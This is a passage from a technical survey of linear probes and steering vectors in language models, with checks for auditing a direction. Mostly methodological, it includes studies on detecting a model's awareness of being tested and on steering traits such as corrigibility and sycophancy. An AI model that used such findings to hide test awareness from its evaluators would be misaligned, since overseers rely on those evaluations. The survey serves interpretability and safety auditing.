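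Much of the sentiment gain seems to come from a mismatch between texts. They had estimated the directions at the end of review passages of up to 120 words, but steered after 24 words and a fixed closing phrase. They then ran a control in which the detector read the steering prompt itself, at the very token where steering begins. The truthfulness control used one question template for both purposes and dropped an instruction that had preceded the steering prompts. The table shows the effect of the chosen direction relative to the difference of means:

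| Concept and model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The detector at $\lambda=\tau$ also became much worse at steering sentiment, with 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means. So a pattern works best when it comes from the same kind of text and token position where it will be used. When that isn't possible, there is reason to try some shrinkage.

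The exception is truthfulness in Gemma. Without the instruction, the effect of the difference of means for truthfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at $\lambda=\tau$, which is among the best detectors, steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a weak difference of means rather than a strong alternative. Even so, a user who chose the pattern by default would have got the weaker steering vector.

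### Other comparisons of detectors and mean differences

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li prove that, among all fixed steering vectors, the difference of means minimises the average squared distance between the steered activations of examples without the concept and the activations of their paired examples with it. This holds for any set of pairs because a mean always minimises squared error. But the distance weights every coordinate equally, including any that the later layers ignore, so the theorem does not directly establish anything about behaviour.

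Im and Li measured behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions about seven traits such as corrigibility and wealth-seeking. Steering with the difference of means gave the target answer an average probability of 71%, compared with 56% for steering with a classifier's weights. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, at least for the trait they plotted, but the classifier's was much shorter, and they tried multipliers only up to 3. Much of the gap may therefore be due to a difference in steering strength.

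Other results in the paper fit that reading. When the model wrote free text, the classifier's vector had the larger effect on three of the seven traits. On questions where the model already preferred the target answer, adding the difference of means lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the classifier's shorter vector raised it by 1 to 12. A vector long enough to move an average negative example across the gap between the classes can move a positive example too far.

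In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had models begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code". To suppress unnecessary tool calls, they steered at the token where the heading starts. In Llama-3.1-70B, a linear detector told the two kinds of heading apart perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but steering with its weights left 1.235 tool calls per maths question, compared with 0.235 for the difference of means. Dividing each coordinate of the difference by its variation, which makes the direction more like a filter, brought no improvement. *SwordBench* (2026) found a similar tendency in image representations. On its simpler datasets, directions computed from basic statistics often steered better despite detecting worse.

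*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of which instruction Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows when two conflict, appears to be a counterexample. The direction that best separated the classes was an "IID mass-mean" vector, but steering with it raised the target behaviour only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic-regression detectors, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530.

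"IID mass-mean" normally refers to the difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance, which is a filter, although the name suggests the plain difference of means. On that reading, the best detector again steered badly, while an average of other filters steered surprisingly well. Averaging may have kept what the four conflicts share and cancelled what was specific to each.

Some logistic-regression directions steer well because they are closely aligned with the difference of means. Herbster and colleagues used such directions to restore much of the honesty and compassion that a malicious system prompt had suppressed.

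### A pattern for the wrong label

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report the result that counts most against steering with patterns. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented things, such as the capital of the nonexistent country Norlandia. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The difference of means between the two groups of questions separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

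The label explains much of this because it describes the question, while the researchers wanted to change the response. If a model recognises an invented name but answers anyway, its pattern for "invented" doesn't include refusal.

The label behind Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" direction does include the response, since most of its positive examples were questions the models had declined to answer. Steering along this pattern, a difference of means, made the models abstain more. Abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma on questions where the model had given a wrong answer that it seldom repeated when asked again. They rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points where the model repeated its wrong answer consistently.

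The direction that worked for Galeone and colleagues came from the model's output weights. It was the average vector for words that open a refusal minus the average for words that open an ordinary answer. Near the end of the network, such a vector is close to the gradient $g$ of the behaviour, so it is neither a filter nor a pattern. It was a mediocre detector of invented names, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

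They also built a detection direction from output weights by contrasting cautious openers such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones. Compared with no steering, rotating this direction 15° toward the refusal direction and adding the result raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler fabrications, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. In a small trial with 20 invented names, the model refused 17 times with the unrotated direction and 18 times with the rotated one, so the benefit of the rotation itself is unproven.

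The paper's headline figure is the cosine between the detection and refusal directions, which was 0.12 in this model and between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested. Galeone and colleagues treat it as a stable signature of the gap between knowing and acting, but overlap between the two word lists could explain it more simply. "I" and "The" are on the same side in both lists, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the word vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another, that overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The researchers also warn that the cosine doesn't predict how steerable a behaviour is.

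### When steering with a pattern is unreliable

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested differences of means for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

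Two properties of the training pairs predicted success. One was how closely the individual differences $\delta_i$ agreed with their mean $\Delta$. If they all have length $L$, their average cosine with the mean is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\delta_i\cdot\Delta}{L\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}=\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{L}.$$

For the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference vector was about twice as long as the mean difference vector, so the cosine between them was about 0.5. For the least steerable behaviours, it was more than four times as long, so the cosine was below 0.25 and no single vector could represent all the pairs.

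The other predictor was d′, the separation of the two classes along the difference of means. Steering worked better for behaviours that the pattern detected better, which makes Gemma's case above unusual. Braun also found that a linear discriminant separated the classes completely, even for behaviours where steering worked badly. This is expected, because he tested the discriminant on the same 1,000 activations he used to fit it, and 1,000 is far fewer than the activations' 4,096 dimensions.

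### Using a filter to decide when to steer

Steering every input equally harms examples that don't need it, so one can use a filter to select which inputs to steer and a pattern as the steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker did this for the "unknown" concept, steering only the questions that the filter flagged before the model answered. The share of correct answers lost to abstention fell from 7.5% to 2.5% in LLaMA and from 3.0% to 0.8% in Qwen. The models kept 65% and 84%, respectively, of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors gained from steering every question. Gemma had lost hardly any correct answers even when every question was steered.

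Steering every question more weakly would also have lost fewer correct answers. But for the same loss, steering only the questions the filter flagged increased abstention more, by 29 points rather than 25 in LLaMA, 25 rather than 12 in Qwen and 17 rather than 15 in Gemma. In LLaMA, flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer worked better than using the filter.

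Herbster and colleagues steer only the tokens that score below their classifier's threshold. Compared with steering every token equally, this preserved more of the model's general abilities and led to much less repetition in long conversations.

### What a steering effect shows about a direction

A detector's accuracy shows that information is present, while a steering effect is evidence that later layers respond to the direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone. But the steering effect has to exceed that of a random direction. In the abstention experiment, a random direction with the same side effect raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7 points in LLaMA and 9 in Qwen.

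A causal effect still doesn't show which concept causes it. Take the confounded pattern from the section on collecting examples, $\Delta=2(v+\rho u)$, where $v$ belongs to the target and $u$ to a second concept. For a small push,

$$f(x+\alpha\Delta)-f(x)\approx 2\alpha\,(g\cdot v+\rho\,g\cdot u).$$

If the readout doesn't depend on the target, the first term is zero, but the direction still steers the model through the confound. The formality vector that produced parliamentary phrases also had a causal effect.

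A direction's label can describe only part of what the direction encodes, as the tool-use vector shows. Chen and colleagues took the vector from text with Markdown headings and applied it, in Llama-3.1-8B, to a JSON format in which those headings never occur. It still removed 64% of the tool calls, so it wasn't merely blocking the word "Code". A vector taken from the JSON format and applied to the Markdown one removed only 15%. The directions evidently encode some information about both tool use and the format.

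Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction for a behaviour. Braun built steering vectors from seven styles of prompt for each behaviour. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average the vectors steered about equally well. If two nearly perpendicular vectors both increase a behaviour, that effect alone doesn't show that either is the direction for it.

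A failure to steer is hard to interpret as well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction that decoded truth perfectly but had no consistent effect when added in small amounts. The model answered none of the test questions truthfully before steering, so the test could detect only an increase in truthfulness, and the added vectors were at most 8.6% of a typical activation's length. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), adding a fixed vector failed to correct a model's medical errors, but erasing the decodable information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model apparently used that information.

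### Carrying directions from one model to another

Filters and patterns also need different treatment when someone moves them between models. Suppose a matrix $M$ predicts model B's activations from model A's, and a separately fitted matrix $R$ predicts A's from B's, apart from constant offsets. A pattern is a displacement, so it goes forward through $M$. A filter is a rule for scoring, so it has to score B's activations after $R$ has translated them into A's:

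$$a_B = M a_A,\qquad w_B = R^\top w_A .$$

The second formula follows from $w_A\cdot(R\,x_B)=(R^\top w_A)\cdot x_B$. Rescaling a coordinate, discussed earlier, is the simplest case.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text for all six ordered pairs of their models. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the carried filters kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own filter. The carried differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. AUROC overstates how well the filters carried over, because it barely changes near its ceiling. Measured by separation, the filters kept 65% to 79%, and in 9 of 12 cases this was still more than the share of the steering effect that the differences of means kept. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from differences between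 the models.

Using the wrong map can greatly reduce performance. Filters sent into Gemma through the map for patterns kept at most 17% of their performance above chance, and in one case scored below chance. In 10 of the 12 cases, steering with filters sent through that map had less effect than steering with the carried difference of means. Someone who has a detector for one model and wants to steer another should therefore convert the detector's weights into a pattern before carrying it across.

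## Checking a direction before relying on it

A direction can have a high AUROC and still be wrong for its purpose. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, and each can reveal a fault that the earlier ones miss. It helps to try them first on an artificial example with a known answer.

### An example with both a distractor and a confound

The example joins Haufe's two channels to the confounded contrast set from the section on collecting examples. Axis 1 carries the target concept, with class means of ±1.5. Axis 2 carries a second concept whose correlation with the target is 0.6. One unit of the second concept moves the activation by 2 along this axis, and the axis also has noise with variance 0.25. Axis 3 contains only a distractor, which it shares with axis 1. The difference of means and the within-class covariance are

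$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}3\\2.4\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&0&-0.30\\0&2.81&0\\-0.30&0&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The auditor has labels for both concepts, so a joint regression can also supply a controlled pattern. The table compares the three directions:

| | Filter | Pattern | Controlled pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (7.1, 0.85, 14.3) | (3, 2.4, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Cosine with the target axis | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1 |
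| AUROC, original data | 0.9997 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| AUROC, concepts uncorrelated | 0.999 | 0.864 | 0.982 |
| AUROC, distractor correlation reversed | 0.915 | 0.981 | 0.982 |

In a real network, nobody knows the target axis, so the second row would be missing. The auditor would have to find the faults using the other rows and interventions.

### Write down what the direction should tell you

A label such as "correctness" is too vague to test. The auditor should write down what the direction is for, what should change its score, and which other concepts should not affect it.

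Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, show why the question's wording matters. They asked language models whether a proposed answer was correct and used a difference of means, computed from standardised activations, to detect correct answers. During fitting, "Yes" always meant "correct", so the direction could represent either the model's judgment or the word it was about to produce. When they changed the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the average AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, it fell from 0.859 to 0.174, far below chance, as expected if the direction mostly followed the word "Yes".

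That direction might suit someone who wants to predict the model's reply, but it would be a poor choice for finding out how the model evaluates the answer. Without a written purpose, the auditor can't say whether the drop is a failure.

### Compute both directions and compare them

The next step is to compute a regularised filter and a difference of means from the same examples, in the same units, and then compute the cosine between them. In the example, it is 0.38, an angle of 68°. A low cosine doesn't show which direction is wrong, but the coordinates where the two differ suggest what to look for.

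Axis 3 has the largest filter weight and a pattern entry of zero, so the filter must be using it to cancel something. Axis 2 has a large pattern entry and a small filter weight, so the class means differ there, but the coordinate varies too much to help much with detection. Axis 2 could reflect a confound or a noisy part of the target, and the auditor needs to look at examples with high and low values on it to find out which.

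A high cosine is only mildly reassuring, because both directions can contain the same confound.

### Compare accuracy on held-out data

The filter in the table is clearly the best detector on new examples from the original source. The pattern and the controlled pattern score almost the same, at 0.981 and 0.982, although one of them is 39° from the target axis.

An AUROC should also be compared with a baseline that uses the inputs alone. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a dataset that researchers use to measure whether language models recognise a test. A classifier with only 725 word-count features separated the test items from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction could therefore score well on this dataset by tracking vocabulary or format. If a word-count classifier does as well as the direction, the auditor should look for harder examples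 before drawing any conclusion about the model.

### Retest with the suspected confound uncorrelated

The retest in the fourth row of the table uses examples in which the second concept is independent of the target. The pattern's AUROC drops from 0.981 to 0.864, while the scores for the other two directions barely change. A drop like this means that much of the direction's original accuracy came from the confound.

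Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves that ordinary accuracy can completely fail to detect a score's dependence on a confound. Let the target $T$ and the confound $N$ each be 0 or 1, and compare the scores $T$ and $T+0.5N$. Both scores are at least 1 for every example with the target and at most 0.5 for every example without it, so both have an AUROC of 1. However, only $T+0.5N$ changes when the confound changes.

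Klein then measured how often this happens in practice by fitting 70 directions per task in each of two language models, using differences of means and two kinds of trained detector at seven layers. The target and the confound agreed in 90% of the training examples. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, 65 of the 70 directions in Qwen2.5-7B had statistically equivalent AUROCs, but changing only the person's gender moved these directions' scores by between 9% and 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Across tasks, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to the confound ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so choosing the most accurate direction does not protect against the confound.

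Such edits are the most direct test when they are possible. In the three-axis example, changing the second concept from −1 to +1 moves the pattern's score by 9.6, while changing the target moves it by 9, so the pattern is slightly more sensitive to the second concept than to the target. Changing the second concept moves the filter's score 16% as much as changing the target does, and leaves the controlled pattern's score unchanged.

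The auditor should also make placebo edits, which change neither concept, to measure how much rewriting alone moves the score. Klein used synonym swaps as placebos, which moved scores by only 1% to 6% of the gap between classes. The auditor should inspect the real edits too. Two language models classified 12% to 22% of a sample of Klein's negation edits as having changed the opinion or a fact, or having broken the text.

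If editing is impractical, labels for the confound make two easier tests possible. The first measures AUROC only on examples where the target and the confound disagree, such as male nurses and female surgeons. The second holds the target fixed and checks whether the score still predicts the confound. The first test isn't enough on its own, because a score that reversed the confound would get a perfect AUROC on the examples it uses.

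Klein selected directions by the first test instead of by overall accuracy. In Qwen, this reduced the effect of the gender edits from 22% of the gap to 13%. When Klein also added candidates with the confound's directions removed, the effect fell to 3% and AUROC fell by 0.002. Fitting on data where the two concepts were uncorrelated also removed most of the effect.

In the restaurant reviews, however, some sensitivity to the confound remained. Klein's target was the reviewer's opinion of the service, the confound was the opinion of the food, and the cosines between their directions were 0.65 to 0.83. If $v$ is a correct controlled pattern and $u$ is the direction of the confound, one unit of the confound changes the score $v\cdot x$ by $v\cdot u$. A pattern can therefore accurately describe how the target changes activations and still fail this test as a detector. This problem doesn't arise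 in the three-axis example, because the two directions are perpendicular. When the directions overlap, a filter fitted to data in which the target and confound are uncorrelated is the better detector.

### Retest with different background variation

The last row of the table shows the effect of reversing the correlation between the noise on axes 1 and 3 while keeping everything else the same. The filter's AUROC falls from 0.9997 to 0.915, below the AUROC of both patterns. An auditor who tested only the confound would miss this weakness.

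For language models, useful retests change the source, format, length or instructions while keeping the concept's label. Jang and colleagues kept the proposed answers fixed and changed how the model had to reply. Their results include both the difference of means and a logistic-regression detector with a tuned penalty, each fitted only on ordinary yes/no questions:

| Instruction | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
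|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means correct (as fitted) | 0.815 | 0.824 |
| "A" means correct | 0.798 | 0.774 |
| "B" means correct | 0.792 | 0.756 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.706 |
| Asks whether the answer is incorrect | 0.650 | 0.732 |

The trained filter lost more accuracy than the difference of means when only the reply symbols changed, but less when "Yes" and "No" swapped meanings. About half of the squared length of the difference of means lay in a small set of directions that changed with the instruction. Neither kind of direction was more robust overall, so the retest should use the changes expected in practice.

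Jang and colleagues also found a fix that needs no correctness labels for the new instructions. They compared activations for the same input under different instructions, found the directions in which these pairs differed most (typically about eight), and removed them from the difference of means. For the correctness task, they left the negated question out of this step, and AUROC on that question still rose from 0.650 to 0.802.

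### Resample the examples, and the wording too

If a direction changes greatly when the auditor recomputes it from another sample, there aren't enough examples to interpret it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of these vectors is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples.

Resampling should cover the final result as well as the vector. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that TCAV scores don't necessarily stabilize when the vectors do. If the true sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can move the score from 0 to 1.

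A stable direction can still be wrong. In the three-axis example with 50 examples per class, repeated estimates of the pattern would typically lie within about 5° of their average, but that average is 39° from the target axis. Resampling the same confounded source will never reveal this error.

Noël's experiment shows that this kind of stability can be misleading. The study put the same task texts into 36 combinations of wording, each contrasting a prompt that announced a test with one that suggested ordinary use. Directions from separate halves of the texts had an average cosine of 0.9995 when the wording was the same, but directions from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37. In one family of four models, the wording also determined whether the measured awareness of tests appeared to rise or fall with model size, with correlations from +0.94 to −0.82 in three examples. An auditor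 should therefore write several versions of the contrast and report the result for each.

### Compare with random and shuffled-label directions

Any large enough push changes a network's output, so a steering effect needs to be compared with the effects of other directions. A random direction shows what a push unrelated to the concept does. A shuffled-label direction is fitted to the same examples with the same procedure, but with the labels randomly reassigned, so it shows how much of the result the procedure can produce without the concept.

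Jang and colleagues used both. They added each direction three-quarters of the way through the network and measured the change in the logit difference between the replies meaning "correct" and "incorrect". One unit of strength was one standard deviation of the activations along the direction:

| Direction | Yes/No | A/B | B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.39 | 1.30 | 0.46 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.0018 | 0.0014 | 0.0050 |
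| Random | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

The direction fitted to the real labels had at least 90 times the effect of either control, and its effect was positive in nearly every combination of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the labels. The direction may not represent only correctness, though, since it failed when "Yes" changed its meaning. Going from one unit of negative steering to one unit of positive steering also raised the share of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3 percentage points in the yes/no format, and by less in the other two.

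Random control directions can have large individual effects that average to near zero, because they push the output up about as often as down. The auditor should report the spread of effects over many controls and the share with effects at least as large as the tested direction's. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction as its control, which lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

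Random directions are also an easy standard to beat. In $d$ dimensions, their cosines with any fixed direction have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so in a large model nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the direction being tested. Moving activations along a random direction also spreads the change over many coordinates in which activations hardly vary. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a stricter control, drawing random directions with the same covariance as real activations. This tests whether any typical direction of variation would have had the same effect.

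Shuffled labels can have the opposite problem. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a difference-of-means direction for resisting a user's mistaken opinions in Qwen3-14B. They adjusted all directions to have the same side effect on unrelated text, then compared the tested direction with 320 ordinary random directions and 320 directions computed from shuffled labels. None of the random directions had as large an effect, but four of the shuffled-label directions did, so the comparison missed the threshold they had set in advance.

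Those shuffled directions came from randomly swapping the two members of each pair. If every pair differed by the same vector $\delta$, each pair would contribute either $\delta$ or $-\delta$, so after rescaling, every control would be the tested direction or its opposite. Real pairs are less uniform, but the cosines between the controls and the tested direction had a standard deviation of 0.577, the spread that random directions would have in three dimensions. A quarter of the controls had a cosine above 0.5, and the four that beat the tested direction all had cosines above 0.8.

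Using more pairs doesn't make the controls less aligned with the tested direction. The part of a control that lies along that direction and the control's total length both shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so their ratio stays about the same. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the controls and the tested direction. If the controls that match its effect are close to it, the failed test is weak evidence against the direction, because the comparison can't distinguish them.

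Noël found that directions made with randomly flipped pairs reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for awareness of tests. The same caution applies here, because those scores ignore a direction's sign, so a control that happened to resemble the original direction or its opposite would also score well. The result still shows that the published scores can't be judged against a chance level of zero.

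### Intervene, and keep the test separate from the tuning

The final check changes the activations or the inputs and measures the output. In the three-axis example, consider two linear readouts that both ignore the target. The table gives each direction's sensitivity as a share of the largest value that any direction of the same length could have:

| Readout | Filter | Pattern | Controlled pattern |
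|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only axis 3 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only axis 2 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0 |

The filter gives a strong false alarm for the distractor readout, and the pattern gives a strong false alarm for the confound readout. Only the controlled pattern correctly gives zero for both. A TCAV score would make the filter look even worse, because it would be 1 for both readouts despite the filter's tiny sensitivity to the confound readout.

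The controlled pattern works here because the auditor had a label for the confound. Without that label, the auditor could still expose both false alarms by editing the target in the inputs, since neither readout's output would change. Comparing the two groups' average outputs would not expose the second false alarm, because the readout of axis 2 differs by 2.4 between the groups.

Interventions on real models also need controls. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" and examined wrong answers to questions the models had answered correctly in at least one random sample. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers. A random direction with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so there is little reason to think the concept direction helped the models retrieve facts.

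Settings chosen for their good results should be tested on new data. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose a layer and strength for steering seven behaviours in four models and fixed them before the final test. The effects on behaviour were similar in both sets of data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Side effects were harder to control. When the chosen settings were allowed to lose one percentage point on three general benchmarks, only 37.5% passed the final test of both behaviour and benchmark performance. With an allowance of three points, 72.7% passed.

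### Choosing by purpose

The purpose determines which direction to try first and which check should decide whether to keep it:

| Purpose | Direction to try first | Main risk | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the concept in familiar conditions | Regularised filter | It relies on a confound | AUROC with the confound uncorrelated |
| Detect it in changing conditions | Regularised filter fitted to varied data | A distractor changes | AUROC in the new conditions, compared with the pattern |
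| Show how the concept changes activations | Controlled pattern | A confound without a label | New contrast sets with other wording and sources |
| Test whether a model relies on it | Controlled pattern with the model's gradient | False alarm from a confound | Edit only the concept in the input |
| Erase it | Filter to measure, pattern to subtract | Information remains, or the edit harms the task | Fit new detectors and retest the task |
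| Steer with it | Pattern from matching texts | The push has a general effect | Many control directions at equal side effect |
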